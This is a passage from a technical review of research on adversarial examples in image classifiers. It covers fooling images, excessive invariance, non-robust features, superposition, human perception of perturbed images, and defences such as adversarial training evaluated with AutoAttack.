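A fooling image only has to make the network assign it to a class with high confidence, which is a weaker condition than matching the activations of a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly changes images and keeps those with the highest scores. One version changed pixel values independently, and the other evolved small formulas that draw regular patterns.

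Both versions produced unrecognisable images that a network for handwritten digits classified with 99.99% confidence. High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet. After 20,000 rounds of independent pixel changes, AlexNet's median confidence was 21.59%, though images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. Regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

These patterns shared some features with the classes the network assigned them. The "starfish" image contained the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues point out that people can often see why the network chose a class once they know its name. Many images repeated one feature, and removing some copies usually lowered the network's confidence slightly. The network seems to count evidence such as stitching without requiring the overall structure of a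 ball. By contrast, GoogLeNet's units for a dog's head and neck do require the right arrangement, so networks can learn some spatial structure without using it for every decision.

Different networks shared some of these features. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet the same label as GoogLeNet did, far more than the 0.1% expected from random choice among 1,000 classes. Nguyen and colleagues favour the explanation that a classifier only has to draw boundaries between classes. The region it assigns to "baseball" can extend far beyond any real photograph of one, and an image deep inside that region can get a very high score.

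Nguyen and colleagues retrained the networks with the fooling images as a separate class. After 15 rounds of retraining, the digit network was as easy to fool as before. The ImageNet network's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of pattern generator into its fooling class, so it had partly learned to detect the generator's style.

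### Excessive invariance

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues call the problem these cases share excessive invariance, meaning that a network ignores changes that matter to the task. Ordinary adversarial examples show the opposite fault, in which a network reacts to changes that should not matter.

To find out where the information goes, they built a network whose layers can all be run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, uses the first 1,000 as ImageNet class scores and ignores the rest. They combined the class scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the first image's 1,000 class scores. The network was about as accurate as ResNet18 on ordinary photographs, with an error rate of 29.5%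 compared with 30.4%.

Each layer of this network can be reversed exactly, so two different images can't match at any layer before the final selection of class scores. The failure can still occur when the earlier layers keep all the information, because the final classifier can ignore some of it. Jacobsen and colleagues found that a separate classifier trained on the ignored numbers was more accurate than the network's own class scores.

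They blame the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If one cue raises that probability to 0.999, the loss is only 0.001, and the network gains almost nothing from a second cue. To test this, they added an artificial cue to handwritten digits during training, then removed or randomised it during testing. In one version, the position of a single pixel revealed the digit, and in the other, each digit had its own type of background texture.

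They also trained the reversible network with a modified loss. A second classifier is trained to predict the class from the ignored numbers, while the main network is trained to make that impossible. This forces information about the class into the scores.

| Network and loss | Error without the pixel cue | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary loss | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Reversible network, ordinary loss | 57.1% | 73.7% |
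| Reversible network, modified loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

All three networks had made almost no errors on the training data. The modified loss helped considerably, and with it, swapping the ignored numbers changed a digit's style but not its identity. The remaining errors are large, and these tests of the new loss used only digits. The tests support the claim that cross-entropy allows excessive invariance, but the results from random networks suggest that architecture also contributes.

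Adversarial training can make this problem worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to resist perturbations up to a fixed size were more vulnerable to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction. If perturbations of that size can turn a 3 into an 8, a network whose prediction stays the same for all of them must misclassify some of the resulting images. This finding may be compatible with the better metamers that Feather and colleagues obtained from adversarial training, because the tests differ. Jacobsen searched near an image for a change that didn't affect the prediction, while Feather and colleagues started from noise and matched all the activations at one stage. Adversarial training could remove many noise-like metamers and still make a network's predictions too stable near real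 images.

### Do the metamer tests exaggerate the difference?

One objection is that gradient descent from noise may favour noise-like solutions even if many other images have the same activations. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not sample a network's metamers evenly. Their recognition rates therefore don't measure what share of all possible metamers people would recognise, and uneven sampling could affect comparisons between models. But even a biased search can show that a network ignores differences that matter to people, because one unrecognisable metamer is enough. The exact reversals by Jacobsen and colleagues add evidence that does not depend on a search from noise.

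Poor matching does not explain the results either. The activations of metamers and originals usually had correlations close to 1, and small differences in how closely they matched did not predict recognition. Adding a preference for smooth images to the optimisation made the metamers somewhat easier to recognise, but adversarial training helped more. Such a preference also changes what the experiment tests, because the optimiser then adds information about natural images that the network itself may lack.

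The human task was lenient because participants only had to name a broad category, not judge whether two images looked identical. With only 16 options, they could also score above chance on badly distorted pictures. People may have peculiar invariances of their own, which researchers can't test in the same way without access to all the activity in a brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture reduced these invariances in networks, so they aren't an inevitable result of learning to recognize things. That is a good argument about networks, but it doesn't show that human vision lacks such invariances.

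In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) address both the starting point and the task. They begin with a natural image and gradually change it along directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet50, adjusting the size of the change based on each participant's answers. The directions come from texture statistics at an early, a middle and a late layer. These statistics measure how strongly pairs of filters respond together over the whole image. Participants see the original and the altered image in random order, then a repeat of one of them, and say which one it was.

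Kamao and colleagues found that people were less sensitive to changes based on early-layer statistics than to those based on late-layer statistics, and they conclude that the network matches human vision less well at early layers. Feather and colleagues found the greatest mismatch at late stages. Both findings can hold because an early layer can respond to texture changes that people overlook, while a late layer does not respond to changes that people find obvious. Kamao and colleagues used one network and asked about appearance, so their result does not show that late layers preserve what people need to recognise an object.

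## Why do the mistakes make no sense to people?

Small perturbations can change a network's answer even though people can't see them or wouldn't count them as evidence. Researchers have proposed that networks use predictive patterns invisible to people, that they rely on texture where people rely on shape, and that the features inside a layer overlap and interfere with one another. Experiments with human participants also give some reason to doubt that the mistakes are as senseless as they look.

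### Predictive patterns that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks rely on patterns in photographs that predict the class well but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. The paper calls these patterns non-robust features.

Their definition covers two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is zero. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average,

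E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

and robust if it still agrees after the worst permitted perturbation δ,

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

A feature that differs only slightly between classes can be the best evidence available. Suppose a classifier has two independent measurements of each photograph. Measurement A averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. Measurement B averages only +0.05 for dogs and −0.05 for cats, but its standard deviation is 0.025. If both follow normal distributions, the classifier would sort 84% of the photographs correctly using A alone and 98% using B alone. The most accurate weighted sum divides each average by its variance, which gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 80. A typical dog then scores 1 × 1 + 80 × 0.05 = 5. If an attacker lowers B by 0.1, the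 score falls to 1 − 4 = −3 and the classifier labels the dog a cat. Lowering A by the same amount only reduces the score to 4.9.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this case and found that adversarial training makes a classifier treat its features as noisier than they are. If this training added 0.1 to each variance in the example, B's weight would fall from 80 to about 0.5. The attack would fail, but the classifier would also lose most of its best evidence.

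#### Training on images with the wrong labels

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues attacked every training image so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabeled the image with that class. A picture that still looks like a dog might be labeled "cat", and only the perturbation fits that label. For CIFAR-10, the perturbation had a Euclidean length of 0.5, or about two brightness steps per pixel value. The researchers then trained new networks from scratch on these images and tested the networks on clean photographs with correct labels.

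| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a clean ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, wrong class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row shows the harder test. If every dog is labeled "horse", the visible dog features predict "horse" perfectly during training, and a network that learned them would call real dogs horses. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new networks must have learned something in the perturbations that also occurs in real photographs.

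The same idea explains transfer. Networks trained on similar data learn similar hidden patterns, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one network reverses it for others. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images, the architectures that learned most from the images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

#### The objections of 2019

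The journal Distill invited researchers to test these claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commentators independently reproduced the relabelling experiment and that no attempt at replication failed.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested whether the perturbations also carried faint traces of ordinary visible features. He trained a linear classifier on ten features that he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy with the randomly labeled images, so visible features explain part of that result. It reached only 6.8% with the images given fixed wrong labels, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in this harder test.

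The most damaging objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built perturbations that fool one network and no other, by minimising

J(f, x, t) + average over i of J(f_i, x, y).

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the wrong class t. The second keeps ten other networks f_i, trained from different random starting points, on the correct class y. These attacks succeeded against f in 98.6% of cases, but only 0.8% transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. A network trained on the relabelled versions of these images was 2.5% accurate on clean photographs. It had learned from the visible content and gave the shifted label in 75.9% of cases.

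Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile patterns in the data. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. Pixel values lie around −1 and +1, so a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. Once a ResNet18 had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer for almost every test image. The same network had still been robust after a single pass through the training data.

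In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that adversarial examples can come from such flaws, and say they never claimed otherwise. They claim that repairing the flaws would leave the useful hidden patterns in place. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, which their account of transfer predicts. They also note that standard networks trained on black and white squares do not become vulnerable without wrong labels or overfitting.

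This reply does not answer all of Nakkiran's criticism. He considers the formal definition empty, because for every robust feature one can construct a fragile function that agrees with it on all real data. The relabelling experiment therefore supports the theory better than the definition does. His replication also weakens a secondary claim, that networks generalise better from the hidden patterns than from the visible ones. With a limit on the total length of the change, his network's predictions matched the hidden patterns slightly more often (33.2% against 27.3%). With a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, they matched the visible ones more often (40.4% against 23.7%).

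Another commentator, Wallace, showed that a network can also learn from a different network's ordinary errors, so the effect does not require adversarial images. The reply printed with his *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* calls this feature distillation, because the wrong labels carry information about the features the first network used. On that reading, the new network can learn to classify clean photographs only if those features are useful.

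#### Real features or shortcuts?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ask whether the hidden patterns are useful for anything except supervised classification. They made one set of images that kept only the features of an ordinary classifier (the non-robust set) and another that kept only those of an adversarially trained one (the robust set). They then trained models on each set without labels and used a linear probe to measure how much of the accuracy obtained from natural images remained. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the non-robust images preserved 64.5% of that accuracy in supervised learning but only 14.1% in a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. The robust images preserved 88.0% and 86.1%, respectively.

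Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. This narrows the theory of Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't refute it, because if a pattern predicts labels, that is enough to explain why a classifier uses it and why an attacker can exploit it. The conclusion counts against the stronger idea that these patterns describe objects in a way people happen to miss.

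Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common each kind of adversarial example is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and compared the copies' combined prediction before and after an attack. If the prediction moved by less than a tenth of the usual difference between clean images of the two classes, the attack had probably exploited a peculiarity of one network. For an ordinary ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the prediction moved this little in 64.3% of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Most attacks at the usual budget of 8/255 therefore seem to change something that separately trained networks share.

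But the copies had the same architecture and training data, so the method would also count a weakness of the architecture as a pattern in the data. A second test offers partly independent support. Crawford and colleagues applied the flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training to the altered images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's class in 95.1% of cases, but examples built to fool only one network returned to the original class in 85.7%.

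The researchers also disagree about training on images that contain only robust features. Ilyas and colleagues found that a network trained normally on such images becomes fairly robust, which would be strong evidence that the vulnerability comes from the data. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network's accuracy was 42.2% under attacks of size 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255, while the adversarially trained network that supplied the features still reached 61.6%. Li and colleagues take this kind of gap as a sign that robust features alone may not be enough for robustness. But Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks at 8/255 again changed features the copies shared, and they conclude that the new network had rebuilt fragile features from the robust images.

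*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that non-robust features respond to small patterns that usually appear with larger ones people can interpret, as a fine weave appears with a basket. An attacker can then change the small pattern without changing the large one.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the theory to medical images such as organ scans. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features. If so, non-robust features can cause errors even without an attacker.

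### Texture and shape

Reliance on texture would explain a different kind of strange mistake, in which the network relies on something people can also see but gives it too much weight. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested this with pictures whose cues conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did so about 22% of the time. When the researchers trained the network on ImageNet pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which makes texture useless as a clue, the share of shape answers rose to about 81%.

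Larger models have come much closer to people in favouring shape over texture. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, report that one version of their model chose shape in 87% of cases. The original diagnosis of texture bias is also disputed. An image of a cat with elephant skin forces a network to choose between two cues, but doesn't show how well it could use either one alone. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed shape, texture or colour separately and concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. This fits the curve and eye detectors in GoogLeNet, which respond to small shapes but don't guarantee that the network uses the whole outline.

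Greater reliance on shape has not made networks robust to adversarial attacks. Geirhos and colleagues found that their retrained network was more robust to many kinds of visible distortion, such as noise. But Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, attribute that improvement to the variety of styles in the training images and consider the greater shape bias a by-product. CLIP relies more on shape than standard ImageNet networks, yet without a defence its accuracy collapses at a perturbation budget of 1/255. Robustness seems to lead to reliance on shape more reliably than the reverse. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that adversarial training makes networks depend less on texture and more on shape.

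Reliance on texture helps explain some visible errors, such as when a network confidently labels a pattern of red stitching a baseball. It is a poor explanation for errors caused by changes of one or two brightness steps, which leave the object's texture and shape looking the same to people.

### Features that interfere

The superposition explanation locates the problem in how a layer stores its features. A layer with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. If it stores more features than that, some directions must overlap. Suppose feature j has the direction v_j, of length 1, and is present with strength a_j. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value that a later layer reads for feature j as

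reading_j = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i).

The sum is the interference from the other features.

A layer with two units can store three features, "fur", "wheels" and "stitching", as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. The dot product of any two arrows is −1/2. A photograph that contains only fur, with strength 1, gives readings of 1 for fur and −1/2 for each of the others. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the overlap causes no error.

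Now an attacker adds a trace of wheels and a trace of stitching, each of strength d. The reading for fur becomes

1 − d/2 − d/2 = 1 − d.

With d = 0.4, fur drops to 0.6. The readings for wheels and stitching rise only to −0.3, so the ReLU still sets them to zero. The three arrows add up to zero, so adding d of two features changes the activations exactly as removing d of the third would, and later layers respond identically to both. A person who could see what the perturbation added would find wheels and stitching, and would have no reason to connect them with less fur.

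An attack that uses more features can add much less of each. If 200 features each have a dot product of −0.05 with "fur", raising all of them by 0.05 lowers the "fur" reading by 200 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5. Natural images rarely contain 200 unrelated features in the right proportions, so ordinary training does little to make a network robust to the combination.

#### Experiments on toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 units and then try to reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when they are rarer, because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere with each other. They varied how rare the features were across 30 networks to change the amount of superposition. More superposition made the networks more vulnerable, except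 that vulnerability dropped when features formed pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

The effect also ran the other way, as adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension. Elimadi (2026) repeated this in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using data built with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which he called non-robust. Adversarial training removed exactly those 70 at all four levels of rarity he tested, including two where ordinary training kept every feature. This would link superposition to the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, because adversarial training drops the fragile features, leaving fewer to overlap.

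But the data almost guarantee that result. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so errors in them counted up to 900 times as much in the squared loss. A network that had to save space for any reason would drop the weak ones first. The networks also reconstruct their inputs instead of classifying them, so a weak feature here isn't a pattern that predicts a label.

Stevinson and colleagues used toy networks that do classify. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. An attack counted as successful only if the network's answer changed while the correct class stayed the same. From the network's weights, the researchers could calculate the best perturbation for turning class j into class k,

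δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the directions that the output layer uses for the two classes. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the compressed layer had one dimension per class and no longer needed superposition, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

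The same experiments suggest why an attack made for one network can also fool another. Separately trained networks arranged their features differently when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

#### What happens in trained image networks

The evidence from real networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis fitted a sparse autoencoder to the activations of ImageNet ResNet18 models with different degrees of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes each set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It reconstructed the activations of more robust models more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 dictionary entries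 on average, and images altered by an iterated attack activated 351. A single-step attack hardly changed the number.

Both findings have other possible explanations. Adversarial training may simply make activations smoother and easier to describe, whether or not features overlap. The autoencoder was trained on the network's activations on other images, so it may need more entries for any unusual pattern. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge the main gap, which is that nobody can yet change the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness. They therefore cannot say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

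Stevinson and colleagues came closer by narrowing the layer just before the output of a vision transformer. They used the output weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would change the scores of the remaining classes, then compared these predictions with the effects of actual perturbations. One attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the average correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

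The second number matters more for ordinary networks, which usually have far more than ten dimensions for ten classes. A transformer without the narrow layer gave a correlation of 0.14 under the weakest setting of weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Stronger weight decay made the network use fewer of its dimensions and raised the correlation to 0.79. Interference between class directions can therefore shape attacks on a trained classifier, but it explains little when the last layer has dimensions to spare. It is still unknown whether overlap among the many features of middle layers explains more. Stevinson and colleagues state that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that vulnerability requires it.

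### Mistakes that become intelligible

A mistake can look senseless just because people don't know which features the network has connected. In *Activation Atlas*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) made such connections visible for GoogLeNet. They collected activations from a million images, arranged them on a map so that similar ones lay close together, and divided the map into cells. They used feature visualisation to generate a picture for the average activation in each cell. They could then sort the cells by how strongly each supported a particular class.

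When researchers compared a network's "grey whale" and "great white shark" classes, one of the pictures that supported the shark looked like a baseball. They pasted a baseball into a corner of a photograph of a grey whale, and the network changed its answer to "great white shark". One guess, made after the fact, is that red stitching on white leather somewhat resembles teeth and gums in an open mouth. The link is clearer in a second case, where noodles supported "wok" over "frying pan". Adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan made the network call it a wok.

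These examples are valuable because the researchers predicted each error from the map before testing it. They do not show that invisible perturbations work the same way, because a baseball in the corner of a picture is visible. The examples are also consistent with both explanations. Sharks and baseballs may share a local pattern that really helps identify sharks in the training photographs, or the network may have stored two unrelated features in overlapping directions.

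### Are the mistakes really meaningless to people?

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues built perturbations that fooled many networks at once and showed people the altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second. Participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made more errors when the perturbation targeted the wrong class than when the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down, so that it was just as large but no longer lined up with the picture. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255 of its range, four times the usual limit, and some of the perturbations visibly altered edges and textures. With unlimited time, people could still recognise the original object.

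Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, mostly used pictures that look like nothing in particular, including the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved. In their first experiment, participants saw 48 such images, each with the network's label and a label from another image, and guessed which one a machine had chosen. About 98% of participants picked the network's label more often than chance, and about 94% of the images showed above-chance agreement with the network. Picking the network's label 55% of the time would count as above chance, so these percentages measure how widespread the agreement was, not how strong.

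Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these data and ran five new experiments. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* they report much weaker and more variable agreement between people and networks, which depended on the images and on the alternative labels offered. They found no agreement for images made by some well-known methods. If a person picks "baseball" over "tractor" for a pattern of red stitching, that shows only that the pattern contains a clue, not that the person sees a baseball. None of this bears directly on photographs with small perturbations.

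Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested small perturbations in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and gave people as much time as they wanted. They showed two altered copies of one photograph side by side. A network would classify one copy as, say, a cat and the other as something different, though the original photograph contained neither. When asked which copy looked more like a cat, people chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than the 50% expected from guessing, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2/255.

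The bias was slight but reliable across many trials, and people had to choose between two pictures that looked almost identical. They would have named the object correctly in both. By comparison, a budget of 3/255 reduced the ordinary network tested by Crawford and colleagues to 3.7% accuracy. People and networks may therefore both be somewhat sensitive to these patterns but weigh them very differently.

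### Compatible causes, different predictions

Simple cases show that several of these causes can produce adversarial examples on their own. Measurements A and B do not overlap, yet a classifier that uses B is easy to fool, so superposition is not necessary. In the classification task of Stevinson and colleagues, the same kind of data gave adversarial examples when the layer was too narrow and none when it was wide enough, so fragile patterns in the data are not necessary either. In Nakkiran's example with black and white squares, wrong labels and overfitting produce adversarial examples without either of these causes. A large network could easily have all these weaknesses at once, and small changes that add up across many inputs, as in the linear explanation, could exploit any of them. Reliance on texture is compatible with the other causes but explains a different kind of error.

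Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition also predicts that training on relabelled images will succeed, because an attack that works by interference activates mixtures of useful features. The experiment therefore shows that overfitting alone can't explain the mistakes, but not whether they come from hidden patterns in the data or from overlapping features inside the network.

Other experiments could distinguish between the two explanations. If superposition is the main cause, giving a network more room for the same features should make it more robust without any change to the training data. If predictive patterns are the main cause, extra room should help little, and removing those patterns from the data should help a lot. Attempts to remove them have so far produced robustness only against small perturbations. Either explanation can account for this result, since the network may have rebuilt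 the patterns or may still be packing its features too tightly.

The explanations also make different predictions about people. Veerabadran and colleagues think the bias they found comes from statistics of natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to, not from the details of a network's architecture. That supports patterns in the data as the explanation for at least part of the effect. If this is right, Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool only one network, should not influence human choices, even when they are allowed to be as large as the transferable perturbations that do.

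## Do defences placed inside the network work?

Most defences placed inside the network fail under strong tests. Those that hold up nearly always rely on adversarial training, which changes the weights in every layer. Its results are therefore the standard for judging a defence at any particular depth.

### Adversarial training and AutoAttack

Adversarial training nests one optimisation inside another:

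minimise over the weights the average of max_{‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε} J(x + δ, y).

Adversarial training involves two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation δ that raises the loss most for each training image x, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten steps of size 2/255 per image and limited δ to 8/255. They estimated that such a training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

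Most researchers test these defences with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks listed in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Two are versions of projected gradient descent with different losses, and one searches for the nearest decision boundary. The last, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches and needs no gradients. A network gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described AutoAttack as the standard tool.

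RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists models' accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model leads its CIFAR-10 table, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. In April 2026, the table had no entries from after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the same model first in June.

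That model learned from 300 million synthetic images, and its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. To find out how much further scale could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. As N and D grow, only E remains, and it corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This extrapolates to about a billion times the computation of their largest run, so the exact ceiling is uncertain.

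People may do no better, since human accuracy was also near 90% in a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, which used images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best model. In about a tenth of cases, the original label no longer fitted the picture. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from the test, which scores answers against the original label even when the attack has changed what the image shows.

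Robust models are also less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared them with ordinary models of the same architecture. On average, the robust models' accuracy was lower by 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The leading CIFAR-10 model is only about one point less accurate than the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison, but that network is smaller and was trained without synthetic images.

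### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A defence can also raise its measured robustness by making the attacker's gradient useless. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". The loss is log(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.13, and the attacker uses its gradient to raise it. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes no prediction, so the perturbations that fooled the network before still fool it. But the loss becomes log(1 + e⁻²⁰⁰), which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, along with its gradient, so an attack that uses this loss has no direction to follow.

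This problem is called gradient masking. In their evaluation of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-layer defence, Zhang and colleagues define it as a gradient that does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. One of AutoAttack's losses ignores the scale of the scores, which avoids the problem in this example. But rounding, randomness and sudden jumps in a layer's output can also mask gradients, and a fixed set of attacks cannot cover every such step.

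An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. If one step of the defence has no useful gradient, the attacker can compute gradients using a smooth approximation of that step and still test the result on the real network. If a step is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outside researchers to run adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags that its result may be too high. These attacks take time and skill, and the leaderboard's website says that they cannot be standardised.

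Some warning signs are easy to check for. An attack with full access to the weights should do at least as well as one that uses only the scores. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found the reverse in two earlier defences and concluded that they mask gradients. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should reduce accuracy to zero, because it can replace the whole image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks for reading ballots, reports that one network kept 16% accuracy under an unlimited iterated attack. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training, can also mask gradients under some settings.

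### Defences in the first layers

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues replaced the first layers of ImageNet networks with a model of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Its striped filters are based on measurements from monkeys and stay fixed during training. The model adds random noise that grows with the response, as in real neurons, and passes the result to ordinary trainable layers.

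With this front end, a ResNet50's average accuracy over several kinds of white-box attack rose from 16.4% to 51.1%. An adversarially trained ResNet50 reached 52.3%, but its accuracy on clean images was 62.4%, compared with 71.7% for the network with the simulated cortex. Dapello and colleagues accounted for the noise by averaging gradients over repeated runs, which makes the result more credible than one from a plain attack. But the attacks were weak. Those that limited the change to each pixel value separately allowed at most 1/255, so the results are little evidence of how the network would perform at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. RobustBench does not accept models with random steps, so it cannot provide that evidence either.

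The noise matters during training as well as during an attack. When Dapello and colleagues trained a network with noise and then switched it off, the network remained more robust than one trained without noise, so the later layers had learned to use less fragile signals. Copying the details of the cortex may matter less, because Feather and colleagues' smoothed AlexNet was about as robust as one with this front end.

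In *Early Layers Are More Important for Adversarial Robustness*, Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) trained part of a network on adversarial examples and the rest in the ordinary way, then measured how much each part contributed to robustness. All layers contributed, but early ones contributed more. Measurements of the perturbation's size relative to the clean signal as it passed through the network agreed with this result. The 2026 experiment that moved layers from robust CLIP models into an ordinary one also found most of the benefit in the shallow layers. Even so, fixing the early layers may not be enough, since a later layer can still amplify any perturbation that gets through.

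### Defences in the middle layers

#### Cleaning the activations

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2019) observed that perturbations make a network's activation maps look noisy, with responses in places that contain nothing relevant. They inserted four blocks that replace the activation at each position with a weighted average over all positions, giving more weight to positions with similar activations. A residual connection adds the original activations back so that the averaging does not erase too much. They trained the whole network on adversarial examples.

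Under a ten-step attack on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, a ResNet-152 with denoising blocks was 55.7% accurate, while the best earlier result was 27.9%. Most of this gain came from better adversarial training, since the same network without the blocks reached 52.5%. The blocks added about three points, and a similar amount under an attack of 2,000 steps.

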